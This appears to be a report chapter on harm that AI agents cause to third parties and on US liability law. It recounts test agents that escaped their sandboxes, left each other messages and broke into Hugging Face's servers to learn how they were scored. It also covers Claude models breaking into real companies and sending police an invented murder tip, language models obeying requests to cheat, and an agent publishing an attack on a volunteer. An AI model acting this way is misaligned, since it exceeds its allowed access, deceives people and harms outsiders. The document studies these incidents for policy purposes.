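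### Passengers against pedestrians

*The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2015) reports six online surveys of between 182 and 451 Americans each. The surveys asked about a driverless car that must either sacrifice its own passenger or kill pedestrians, who are the third parties in this case.

In the first survey, 76% of respondents thought it more moral for a self-driving car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Approval averaged 23% when the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian. In another survey, respondents imagined riding with a family member or another companion, and rated how likely they were to buy two kinds of car on a scale up to 100. The median was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that minimised deaths, though they still rated the second car as more moral.

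In a further survey, people divided 100 points among several ways of programming a car. A car that would kill its passenger to save ten people got a median of 50 points for morality, 50 as a car for others to have, and 33 as a car to buy. Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma. Each person is safer if everybody else buys the self-sacrificing car, and safer still if they don't buy one themselves.

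The usual remedy is a rule that binds everyone, but respondents didn't want that either. Support for legally requiring the sacrifice stayed below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario. The median likelihood of buying was 59 for an unregulated car and 21 for one that the government required to minimise deaths. Such a rule could even cost lives. Suppose crashes kill 1,000 people a year in some region, driverless cars would prevent 900 of those deaths, and a rule favouring pedestrians would save five more. If the rule put off the switch to driverless cars by a single year, it would need 180 years to make up the loss. (The 90% reduction is the optimistic figure that Bonnefon and colleagues cite, and the rest is invented.)

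The respondents were volunteers who were paid 25 cents and weren't actually buying a car. They knew from the scenarios exactly who would die, which no real driver knows, and Bonnefon and colleagues caution that opinions about such a new subject might change. The dilemma is also unusually harsh, because the buyer protects strangers by risking their own life. An AI agent's customer would more often give up a little money or convenience, such as three places on a waitlist, and far more people might be willing to do that. But the benefit to strangers is smaller and harder to see, and nobody will admire the customer for the sacrifice.

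### Asking a machine to cheat

Buyers influence harm through the instructions they give as well as the products they choose. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, studied this with a game in which people privately see ten rolls of a die and report the results. Each report pays one cent per spot. An honest player makes 35 cents on average, while a player who always reports a six makes 60.

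The first study assigned 597 people either to report die rolls themselves or to have a machine do it. Some told the machine which number to report for each possible roll. Others trained it on a set of examples they chose, either honest, partly dishonest or all sixes. The last group set a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit". A second study let 801 people decide whether to delegate, and about half did. The rates for those who delegated were close to the rates in the first study.

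| How the reports were made | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| By the participant | about 95% |
| By a machine following exact rules | about 75% |
| By a machine learning from chosen examples | about 50% |
| By a machine given a goal on a dial | about 15% |

The dial lets people profit from a lie without stating one, and Köbis and colleagues think this makes cheating feel less wrong. They may have exaggerated the drop in honesty, because they counted anyone who moved the dial even one notch from full accuracy as cheating, and some participants may have seen a middle setting as a reasonable compromise. The main results held, however, when they relabelled the dial and when they compared the size of the reported numbers.

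Most customers type their instructions to a goal-directed AI service, and typing produced much less cheating than the dial, although the dial is otherwise the closest of the four methods to how customers use such a service. When 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, they judged that about 25% of their own instructions asked for some dishonesty, with no clear difference between instructions for machines and for people. The 15% honesty rate is therefore a better warning about products with a profit setting, such as pricing software, than about agents in general.

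Human and machine agents differed more in how often they obeyed the instructions. People hired as agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating, even though obeying earned them more. The four language models carried out about 95% of such requests in the die game. An employee who refuses to cheat protects outsiders at no cost to them, and a company that replaces that employee with an obedient model removes the protection, perhaps without intending to.

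The die game has no obvious victim, so Köbis and colleagues repeated the comparison with a tax. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and owed 35% of it to the Red Cross, a cause that most of them strongly supported. On average, they intended human agents to declare 85.0% of their income and machines to declare 82.9%. On $100 of earnings, the charity would lose $5.25 with human agents and about $5.99 with machines. The choice of agent therefore made little difference to what people asked for. The models carried out about 60% of the requests to declare nothing, again well above the rate for human agents.

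A reminder about fairness and integrity did little to stop most of the models from cheating in the die game. A sentence at the end of the user's request that explicitly forbade false reports worked best. But a customer who wants the model to cheat won't add that sentence, so the developer or deployer would have to write one for every kind of task. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old. Newer models may refuse more often, though Andon Labs found recent ones lying to suppliers without being asked to.

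In another experiment, Köbis and colleagues showed participants how different agents had reported earlier die rolls and let them choose one. Participants preferred the dishonest agents, whether human or machine. This is the most discouraging result for anyone who expects buyers' choices to protect third parties, because the buyers had good information about the agents' conduct and used it to find one that would cheat for them.

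Delegation had similar effects before AI. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people who could choose a human agent to share out money tended to choose those who gave the least away. In the paper's own experiment, as its title indicates, delegating to artificial agents encouraged prosocial behaviour. Members of a group in a collective risk dilemma must contribute enough to a common fund or risk losing what they have kept, so an agent that contributes generously helps protect the person who chose it. In the tax study, the loss fell on a charity and the person giving the instructions kept the money. The two results are compatible if people delegate generously when they share in the loss and selfishly when somebody else bears it.

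### Whether buyers' demand reaches strangers

Liability can make buyers bear part of the loss. Boun My, Jacob and Lefebvre (2024), in *AI devices and liability*, tested this in a laboratory where participants played an AI provider, a producer and a consumer of a device that can cause accidents. Making the provider and producer liable reduced their misconduct, and making consumers liable gave them more reason to control a partly autonomous device. Consumers were less inclined to buy a fully autonomous device, which they couldn't control. Boun My and colleagues conclude that holding the producer liable is important for consumers' confidence in the technology, especially when it is fully autonomous.

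That finding gives producers a commercial reason to accept some liability, especially where buyers fear a loss of their own. A producer's promise to pay is worth little to a buyer if accidents hurt only strangers and the buyer isn't liable. A carmaker could advertise that it will compensate injured passengers, but a promise to compensate people on waitlists would probably sell few AI assistants.

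Suppose customers do care a little, and would pay ten cents to spare strangers a dollar of harm. If they could tell which services were safer, their concern would add 0.1 to the share of harm the company bears. In the earlier example of a $100 million accident, that alone would not lead the company to spend anything on care. If courts already made it bear 0.2, the extra 0.1 would cut the expected harm from $7.07 million to $5.77 million. Modest concern from customers therefore reduces harm more when it adds to liability than when it replaces it. The ten cents is an invented figure, and Bonnefon and colleagues' points and likelihoods don't convert into a price.

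Better information would strengthen this effect only where customers dislike the harm. A public ranking of how much money agents extract from suppliers could backfire, because some buyers would use it to pick the agents that extract the most. Demand can protect people who aren't buyers when the same fault threatens both groups, but when harming a stranger earns the customer money, someone other than the customer has to make that harm expensive.

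## Recorded harm to outsiders from AI agents

How much that harm should cost those responsible depends on how much of it there is. Simulations and hypothetical examples can't show that, but real cases have occurred since 2025, many of them in the summer of 2026. In some, the agent's goal rewarded the harmful act, and in others it gave no weight to the person who was hurt. Other losses are individually trivial and matter only because there are so many of them.

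People have also used agents to cause harm deliberately. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used the company's coding agent to attack about 30 organisations. This section excludes such attacks because the user chose the victims, though they may well do more damage than everything described below.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where people share AI models and datasets. In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could attack software. In each of the test's 898 tasks, an agent must exploit a weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden answer called a flag. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. The company had reduced its usual safeguards to see the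 models' full abilities. There were 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved, and some tasks may have no solution.

Agents that were stuck on those tasks got out of the test environment, reached the internet and began leaving each other messages. Of the tasks they discussed, 93% were among the 198 unsolved ones. By July 11 they were inside Hugging Face's systems, where they ran code on dozens of servers and obtained private data and passwords.

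Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, an investigation on behalf of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that the main motive was to learn how the scoring worked, whereas OpenAI (2026) had earlier described the models as looking for the test's solutions. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flags, but they believed an automated scorer would also check whether they had found them in the intended way.

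The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version made no such check, so the attack did not raise their scores. In the gym case the customer moved up a place, but in the Hugging Face case an outsider suffered a large loss and nobody gained anything, which makes it an unusually clear case of too little care. OpenAI could have removed the tasks that seemed impossible or given the agents an acceptable way to give up.

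The agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task but joined anyway because they thought the research would help other agents. Of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack took off, more than 90% quickly took part, and at least one refused. The three investigators had only six days at OpenAI, looked mostly at a single week and could not run the main model. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though the investigators say they noted any important removals.

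### What Hugging Face and others lost

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and cut off access on July 13. The company reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that the agents had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Staff rebuilt the compromised machines, replaced the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. They brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the break-in to the police. They also advised users to replace their own access tokens, which made a little extra work for many people.

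Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face* reports that the company rebuilt around a third of its infrastructure. The figure comes from a post-mortem that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, published with input from Hugging Face. The agents had scattered pieces of code from the test across the servers, and staff had trouble telling these from real malicious software, so they rebuilt any system they had doubts about.

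A good part of the bill was probably for checking what the agents had done, rather than for repairing damage. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, quotes a Hugging Face employee who found that the agents had only simulated every destructive command they sent to its cloud systems. Most of their roughly 17,600 actions failed. But a company that finds an intruder in its systems can't assume the intruder was harmless, so it has to spend about as much on checking whether or not there was damage.

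Another developer's safeguards made the attack harder for Hugging Face to investigate. The team first tried to analyse it with Anthropic's models, but their filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked much of the work. The team then switched to an open model that it could run on its own machines.

The data belonged to several parties. Some of it came from Hugging Face's internal datasets. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, a released OpenAI model, copied some private evaluation data hosted by Hugging Face into a public dataset. The agents also used credentials that account holders had left exposed online. In its first disclosure, Hugging Face said it was still working out whether the break-in had affected partners' or customers' data, and that it had found no sign of tampering with the public models it hosts.

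The agents also got into one account on each of four other services, using credentials they found online. They used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read what was in the remaining two. OpenAI didn't name the services. A customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, had also left a program open to the internet, and the agents used it as a base for the main attack. They did not compromise Modal's own systems. These account holders had been careless with their passwords and programs, so they could have prevented part of the harm, as the gym's software supplier could have.

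OpenAI helped with the investigation and gave Hugging Face access to models for cyber defence, but the steps it listed in July included no payment. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, asked for $100 million worth of computing to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. His request is not an estimate of the loss, and neither company has put a price on the damage, so nobody can calculate the share that OpenAI bore. A full calculation would also have to include OpenAI's own losses from delayed research and any losses in court.

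OpenAI had some warning. In late May, one of its teams saw an agent using a message board and getting internet access that the company had not allowed. In early July, agents overloaded an internal system until it failed. Staff rebuilt it and restarted the tests, but the agents broke out again two days later (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). OpenAI was best placed to prevent the harm, but its own alarm came on July 19, three days after Hugging Face had publicly reported an attack by an unknown AI.

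The economic models treated testing as a form of care, and OpenAI was running this test to find out how dangerous its models were. A fuller model would need to include precautions that carry risks of their own. A court that rewarded companies for the amount of testing they did would overlook those risks.

### Other tests that reached strangers

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six of 141,006 test runs, Claude models got into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding with the company that built the tests. In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident that its first search had missed.

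The table lists these four cases along with a false tip to the police and some tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute.

| Model | Harm to outsiders | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 (January 2026) | Broke into third parties' systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic found it in August |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company in four runs, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records | No run stopped because the target was real |
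| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that ran on 15 systems, then entered a security company's database | The software site removed it after about an hour |
| Unreleased Claude model | Broke into one company's application | Stopped when it concluded that the company was real |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (July 2026) | Sent police an invented tip about a homicide | Police flagged it as spam and didn't investigate |
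| Claude Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, in UK tests | 19 actions outside the limits of the test, in 10 of 122 runs | Institute discovered them on July 28 |

The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 hadn't noticed anything, so Anthropic's share of that harm was zero until it looked and told them. Rivals that never search keep their share low, which is a poor incentive and may be one reason why so few companies have published anything comparable.

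First accounts can also understate the harm or the models' part in it. In July, Anthropic described the Opus 4.7 case as access to several hundred rows of data and did not mention deleted records. It also called the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models. After a longer study, it concluded that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified continuing and had pursued their task recklessly. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling the model to attack something.

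Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that the model sent the tip after Anthropic asked it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The instructions forbade logging in, making purchases, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid filling in forms. On a page about an unsolved killing, the model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" nearby, although the page contained no description.

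The police lost very little because a filter caught the message, but a more plausible tip could have taken up detectives' time or drawn suspicion to an innocent person. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the authorities criticised Anthropic for taking two months to tell them. A list of forbidden acts will always have gaps like this one. The rule to change only what the task requires, which worked in the experiment on agents doing each other favours, would not have helped either, because the model was choosing its own tasks.

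Anthropic disclosed other actions at the same time, including visa forms that Claude models filed during tests (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*). Models also exploited flaws in outside servers and got around restrictions on data that its owners sell, so those owners lost fees they should have received. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access in all its internal tests until it is confident that its monitoring works.

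Meta also disclosed an incident that summer. CovertSwarm, a security firm, groups it with those at OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK institute, and argues that the systems around an agent set its real limits, rather than written instructions. The Anthropic cases support this, since the models were told they had no internet access but still had it. In the UK case, however, the researchers had deliberately allowed internet access and had not told the models to avoid it, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).

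### Thirty edits to a chemistry wiki

Most outsiders affected by agents have lost far less than Hugging Face. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (Nolan, 2026) reports that volunteers found traces of agents apparently built by OpenAI. The agents made close to 30 edits to a chemistry wiki run by a high school teacher, leaving links to help each other with their tasks. They requested one page of Vanderbilt University's news site tens of thousands of times. They also used other people's access keys to collect crime statistics from a public FBI database. OpenAI had not disclosed any of this.

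A teacher might need an hour to clean up thirty edits. No one will sue over a lost hour, or even spend much effort finding out who was responsible. Small losses like this can therefore fall almost entirely on outsiders, even if the law works well for large ones.

Unsolicited email shows how these harms could grow. AI Village is a public experiment in which the non-profit Sage gives a group of agents a shared goal, computers and email accounts. Sage reported in late 2025 that its Claude agents had written about 300 emails to charities and games journalists in two weeks, most containing errors or fabrications. Many never arrived because the agents had made up the addresses. That Christmas, an agent with the goal of performing random acts of kindness sent a thank-you note to the programmer Rob Pike, who replied furiously in public. Sage then told its agents not to send unsolicited email.

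One such message takes up a few seconds of its reader's time. But if a billion agents each sent one unwanted email a week, and each email took ten seconds to delete, people would lose about 2.8 million hours a week, the working time of some 70,000 full-time employees. Sage needed only one sentence to fix the problem, and made the change after a famous recipient complained loudly, which most recipients can't do.

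The agent that published an attack on a volunteer also ran on OpenClaw, the program in the gym case. In February 2026 it submitted a change to matplotlib, a free library that scientists use to draw charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the library, rejected the change because the project wanted a person to take responsibility for each contribution. The agent then looked up his past work and published an article accusing him of prejudice and insecurity. It later apologised. The agent's operator came forward anonymously and denied telling it to write the article.

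If that is true, an agent designed to get its code accepted disregarded Shambaugh's reputation in the process. Otherwise, this was ordinary harassment with an unusual tool and doesn't belong in the count. Either way, Shambaugh bore the loss, and the unidentified operator bore almost none of it.

### Crawlers and bug reports

Crawlers are programs that copy web pages in bulk, often to train AI models or to help them answer questions. Most are too simple to count as agents, but AI services rely on them, and websites that sell nothing to AI companies have to pay for the traffic. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity behind Wikipedia, reported in April 2025 that its bandwidth use for images and videos had grown by 50% since January 2024, mostly because of crawlers. Automated programs made about 35% of page views but 65% of its most expensive traffic. Crawler traffic costs more to serve because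 crawlers go through everything, while people mostly read popular pages, which the foundation can store close to its readers.

The companies now bear some of that cost. Wikimedia sells a faster feed of its content, and in January 2026 it named Amazon, Meta and Microsoft among the buyers. Economists hope for this kind of bargain, in which the outsider becomes a supplier and the price reflects the cost. But Wikimedia has a product, a staff and a famous name, while the chemistry teacher has no practical way to charge OpenAI.

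Volunteers who maintain software have a similar problem with machine-written reports. Curl is a free program that moves data across the internet and runs on billions of devices. From 2019 the project paid people who found security flaws, a total of over $100,000 for 87 confirmed flaws. Later it also received reports that a language model had written and nobody had checked. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, said that fewer than 5% of reports in 2025 described a real flaw, down from more than 15% in earlier years. He stopped the payments at the end of January 2026.

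Suppose a machine-written report takes a minute or two to produce and has a 1% chance of earning $1,100. It is worth $11 on average to the sender, so sending nearly worthless reports is profitable even for someone who doesn't want to waste anyone's time. By Stenberg's account, each report takes three or four people half an hour or more, which adds up to at least an hour and a half of the project's time. A refundable $20 deposit would make sending the same report unprofitable on average, though it would also deter some honest researchers.

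Ending the reward removed the incentive, but it also hurt people who find real flaws and may have harmed everyone who uses curl. AI has also helped the program. In September 2025 the researcher Joshua Rogers used AI tools to find problems that led to dozens of corrections. A full account of the externality would subtract those gains from the wasted hours, but nobody has tried to produce one.

### What would have prevented each kind of harm

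| How the harm arose | Cases | Who bore the loss | What came back to whoever could have prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goal rewarded it | Hugging Face, the Claude break-ins | The companies attacked and their users | Bad publicity, clean-up work, interrupted testing |
| The goal ignored it | The police tip, AI Village's emails, the matplotlib article (if the operator is telling the truth) | Police, recipients, one volunteer | Complaints, or nothing if the operator is anonymous |
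| Small uses added up | Crawlers, bug reports, edits to wikis | Charities, volunteers, public websites | Payments to Wikimedia from some companies, otherwise very little |

The Hugging Face case fits the first row only from the agents' point of view, because the scorer gave no credit for the attack. The distinction is still useful because the remedies differ. When the goal rewards harm, the developer has to change the task or the scoring, and in both companies' tests the task was to break into something. When the goal ignores harm, one added instruction may be enough if somebody has thought of the danger. When harm adds up across many users, no single user does enough of it to justify a lawsuit, so a charge or a limit on volume is likely to work better than damages.

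In the first two groups, the company that caused the harm was nearly always running a test and had no customer, so buyers' preferences had no direct influence. This pattern may change as more people use agents at work, but it may also reflect who keeps records. AI companies save and search the transcripts of their own tests, while a travel agency whose booking agent annoys strangers probably doesn't keep or search its transcripts.

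### What a count of incidents can show

Several organisations collect cases like these. The AI Incident Database gathers mainly news reports, with one entry for each event, so a count of its entries gives the gym waitlist case the same weight as a break-in at a major company. Such databases are good for showing that a kind of harm can happen and for finding recurring causes, but they are nearly useless for estimating how often the harm happens.

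An incident rate is the number of incidents divided by the number of uses, so it can vary enormously depending on which uses are counted.

| Tests | Runs with an incident | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| One UK test with open internet access | 10 of 122 | 1 in 12 |
| Anthropic's first search | 6 of 141,006 | 1 in 23,500 |
| Anthropic's wider search | 7 of about 481 million | 1 in 69 million |

Anthropic's wider search covered many transcripts in which the model could not reach anyone, which lowers the rate. It also counted only the four serious incidents, leaving out false tips, for example. The UK test gave the models the skill and the opportunity to do harm, which raises the rate. None of these figures describes customers' use, where the safeguards are on but the tasks are far more varied. Most public databases do not record the number of uses.

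A rising count of incidents is hard to interpret without knowing how much people used agents. oracore.dev's *Rogue AI Incidents 2025–2026* describes a collection of 698 incidents and a fivefold rise within six months. If use also grew fivefold, the risk per use didn't change. The collection drew on transcripts that people had made public, so it depends on what users notice and choose to post. It probably misses more of the harm to outsiders, who have no transcript to post, than of the harm to users, who readily share stories about agents deleting their files.

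Disclosure also distorts the picture in other ways. At the start of July 2026, a database built from news reports would have contained none of the Claude break-ins, although the first had happened in January. A few weeks later, the same database would have made Anthropic look worse than companies that had published nothing. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies and wants companies to log such incidents systematically. A shared log would help with the missing cases if companies had to report both what they found and how many runs they had searched.

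Few log entries give the loss in money or hours, or record whether the victim received any compensation. Without that information, economists can't work out what share of the harm a company bears, even if the log includes every incident.

### The largest loss so far

Leaving aside automated vehicles, which have killed pedestrians, the break-in at Hugging Face is the largest verified loss that AI agents have caused to outsiders without a human intending it. No figure for its cost has been published. If 100 engineers had spent a month on the clean-up at $25,000 each, labour would have cost $2.5 million. Delangue's request for $100 million is a generous upper guess. Nobody reported an injury, and the company kept operating.

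The guesses for the damage in the Hugging Face case range from about $2.5 million to $100 million. American officials estimated that NotPetya, malicious software that spread around the world in 2017, did $10 billion of damage, 100 times the highest guess. The accident in the judgment-proof example would do $100 billion. OpenAI could easily pay even the highest guess for Hugging Face, so no recorded case of this kind has yet involved a company that couldn't cover its damages.

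The agents could have done more damage than the size of the loss suggests. They gained administrator-level access to several groups of servers at Hugging Face, whose files a large part of the AI industry downloads. They were looking for clues about a scorer, and they only simulated their destructive commands. Agents with the same access but a different method of pursuing a good score could have altered or deleted what they found, and the loss would have spread to everyone who relied on it. Hugging Face's defences stopped the agents after about two days, but until then the main limit on the damage was what the agents were trying to do.

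## What the law makes AI companies pay for

OpenAI could afford to pay for the damage at Hugging Face, but it is much less clear that the law requires it to. In a hypothetical case, an AI agent working for one of its developer's business customers gets into the servers of an online marketplace and corrupts its records. The marketplace spends $600,000 checking and rebuilding its systems and loses $200,000 in profit while it is closed. The shops that sell through it lose another $200,000. The developer could have prevented these losses with a $300,000 precaution.

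Most American law on injuries comes from the states. California's matters most here because both lawsuits over Hugging Face are in its courts.

### Break-ins that nobody intended

The main federal hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, fits the marketplace's loss well. It lets victims sue for the cost of investigating a break-in and restoring data, and for business lost in the meantime, if the losses reach $5,000. But the defendant must have meant to get in. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, notes that intent is hard to attribute to an agent acting on its own. When an employee breaks into a rival's computers for the company's benefit, a court can often treat the employee's intent as the company's. No settled rule lets a court do this with a model, even if the model writes in its reasoning that the access is unauthorised. The act also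 rules out suits over negligent software design.

California's hacking law makes an intruder pay what the victim spends checking whether anything was changed, even if nothing was. That would cover much of Hugging Face's costs, but this law, too, applies only to people who act knowingly. The laws that best fit this kind of loss therefore require knowledge, which is the hardest state of mind to prove.

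Stanciuc reports that Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favours broad liability, warns that an AI agent might do something that would be a crime if a person did it, without anyone being liable. This is clearest when the developer and the user both took reasonable care and neither wanted the harm, in which case the victim bears all of it. If either was careless, the victim can sue for negligence.

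### Proving carelessness

To win a negligence case in California, the marketplace must show that the developer owed it a duty of care and caused it a loss by breaking that duty. The claim can succeed even if the marketplace had no relationship with the developer. The California Legislature's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis of a bill on AI liability, gives the example of a company that skips safety tests on its navigation software. A car using the software speeds up at a road closure and hits a pedestrian. The pedestrian can sue because the company owed a duty to the general public as well as to its customers.

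It is harder to show what reasonable care would have been. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios that courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to hold its makers strictly liable under current law. Victims would then have to prove that a company was at fault in its testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, and the norms for all of these are still emerging. Calo still thinks negligence law can push companies toward better testing and controls, much as it has in computer security.

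The legal standard depends on what people know at the time. Before July 2026, a developer might have argued that nobody expected agents to attack a stranger to pass a test. A developer that ran the same test now with a weak barrier to the internet would have trouble making that argument.

Courts can also find a company negligent even if it followed its industry's usual practice. In the 1932 *T.J. Hooper* case, two tugs lost their barges in a storm that a radio forecast would have warned them about. The court held the tugs' owner responsible for not supplying radios, though few tug owners did at the time. This partly answers Weil's concern that a developer could follow every accepted practice and still be dangerous, but it doesn't help when nobody knows of a precaution that works.

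The developer usually holds the best evidence, but the law professor Anat Lior told Axios that courts can sometimes infer fault without examining the system. If a driverless car runs a red light, that alone may be enough to infer fault. An agent's break-in to a stranger's servers looks similar, but it has more possible explanations. For example, a user may have asked for it, or an attacker may have tricked the agent.

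### Whether a model is a product

Strangers can use product liability law only because courts dropped a 19th-century rule that generally required people to have a contract with a manufacturer before they could sue it. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) describes how *MacPherson v. Buick* ended that limit in the early 20th century, after which even a pedestrian hurt by a defective car could sue its maker.

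Strict liability still applies mainly to manufacturing defects, where one item differs from its blueprint, like a soda bottle with a hairline crack. Copies of a model are identical, so a victim will normally have to argue that the design is defective. Most courts then weigh the design's risks against its benefits, which makes the case much more like a negligence case. Some also require the victim to identify a safer design that keeps the benefits. Comparisons of how often different models break rules, like the one by Li and colleagues, could help victims do this.

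Courts have traditionally applied strict liability to products and not to services, which has protected doctors, accountants and travel agents. An AI agent that books holidays provides a travel agent's service, but its developer supplies the same software to everyone, as a manufacturer does with a product. Sharkey argues that courts should treat AI as a product because it can cause harm on a large scale. Liability could then also reach companies further up a long supply chain, since the maker of a defective component can be liable for harm the finished product causes. Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI over ChatGPT includes a strict liability claim, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), so a court may have to decide whether ChatGPT is a product.

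Product liability might not help Hugging Face even if a court agreed with Sharkey. It normally begins when a company releases a product to the market, and the attack came from a test that included an unreleased model. Most of the other recorded break-ins also happened in tests. Negligence law does not require that the product was released.

### Financial losses and divided blame

Negligence law generally doesn't compensate people who lose money without suffering an injury or damage to their property. In 2015, a leak at a gas storage site near Los Angeles drove thousands of people from their homes, and local businesses lost their customers. The California Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the gas company did not have to compensate those businesses for purely financial losses, partly because such claims would have no clear limit. For the same reason, the shops in the example would probably get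 nothing. The marketplace has a better claim because the agent corrupted its records, but courts have disagreed about whether data counts as property for this purpose.

The marketplace also has to show that the developer's carelessness caused the break-in. The developer may reply that the deployer gave the agent too much access, or that the marketplace left a password exposed. Courts can divide the blame. In 2025, a Florida jury assigned Tesla a third of the responsibility for a fatal crash. The table shows the loss at each of these steps, using invented odds and percentages.

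| Step | Developer's expected bill |
|---|---|
| The developer pays for the whole loss | $1,000,000 |
| The shops can't recover their losses | $800,000 |
| The marketplace has an even chance of proving its case | $400,000 |
| The court assigns the developer 60% of the blame, the deployer 30% and the marketplace 10% | $240,000 |

The developer bears 24% of the harm, so it saves $60,000 by skipping the $300,000 precaution. The marketplace can expect to recover $360,000 from the two defendants together. If suing would cost more than that, as it easily could with technical experts on both sides, the marketplace won't sue and the developer will pay nothing.

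One California rule can instead increase what a developer owes. Under it, any defendant partly at fault for a financial loss can owe all of it except the share that was the victim's fault. If the deployer is bankrupt, the developer's expected liability rises to $360,000, which makes the precaution worth paying for.

### What a contract can change

A customer whose records the agent damaged would probably have agreed in advance to a limit on damages. OpenAI's consumer terms, for example, have capped its liability at $100 or the past year's fees, whichever is greater. The marketplace never accepted any terms, so no cap applies to its claim. A stranger can therefore be entitled to far more than a customer for the same damage.

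Developers can still use contracts to make business customers reimburse them for claims by third parties. The marketplace would receive the same amount, but the developer's share would fall from 24% to zero as long as the deployer could pay. De Chiara and colleagues' model suggests that this is a bad arrangement when deployers can't tell how safe an AI model is.

As AI accounts become common, more victims will have one with the developer. In 2024, Disney tried to move a lawsuit over a woman's death at a restaurant into private arbitration, partly on the grounds that her husband had once signed up for its streaming service. It dropped the argument after a public outcry. An AI company could try a similar argument against a victim who had an account, though a court might well reject it.

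### California's ban on blaming the AI

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in effect since January 1, 2026, applies to defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the person suing. They may not argue in their defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Maggy Krell, the law's author, called it a "simple but powerful guardrail" (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, 2025).

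The argument it bans comes from the ordinary law of causation. A defendant can sometimes avoid liability if an independent event comes between their carelessness and the injury. A developer might have claimed that an agent's own decision was such an event. According to the California Legislature's analysis, no court had yet ruled on this defence. Companies facing AI lawsuits had relied on other arguments, such as free speech or the federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post.

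TechNet, an association of technology executives, objected that the bill risked creating strict liability. The final text makes that unlikely, because defendants may still present evidence about whether they caused the harm, whether they could have foreseen it and whether others were at fault. The marketplace would still have to prove that the developer was careless.

A developer can no longer argue that the agent acted on its own, but it can still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. The two arguments will often rest on the same evidence, and judges will have to decide which one a developer is making. If they tend to favor developers, the law will change little. Its clearest effect is that developers don't automatically face less liability when their agents are more autonomous.

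### The lawsuits over Hugging Face

Hugging Face is the obvious plaintiff against OpenAI, but it had not sued by the start of October 2026. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued instead on September 29. Its founder, Tyler Whitmer, said there were "structural reasons" why Hugging Face had not sued, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). The share of harm that a developer pays for depends on whether its victims are willing to sue.

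LASST was not the victim of the hack, so it relies on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties challenge business practices that break other laws. LASST alleges that OpenAI broke the state's hacking law by entering Hugging Face's systems without permission, taking data and introducing harmful code. It also cites section 1714.46 to stop OpenAI from blaming the agents.

The hacking claim requires knowledge. In *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, Lotz (2026) reports LASST's theory that OpenAI's staff caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". Willful blindness usually means believing that something is very likely and deliberately avoiding confirmation. LASST points out that OpenAI switched off safeguards against hacking and gave the agents tasks they couldn't solve as intended. OpenAI also knew from earlier escapes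 that its agents could reach the internet. It will be harder to show that anyone at the company thought the agents would then break into somebody else's computers.

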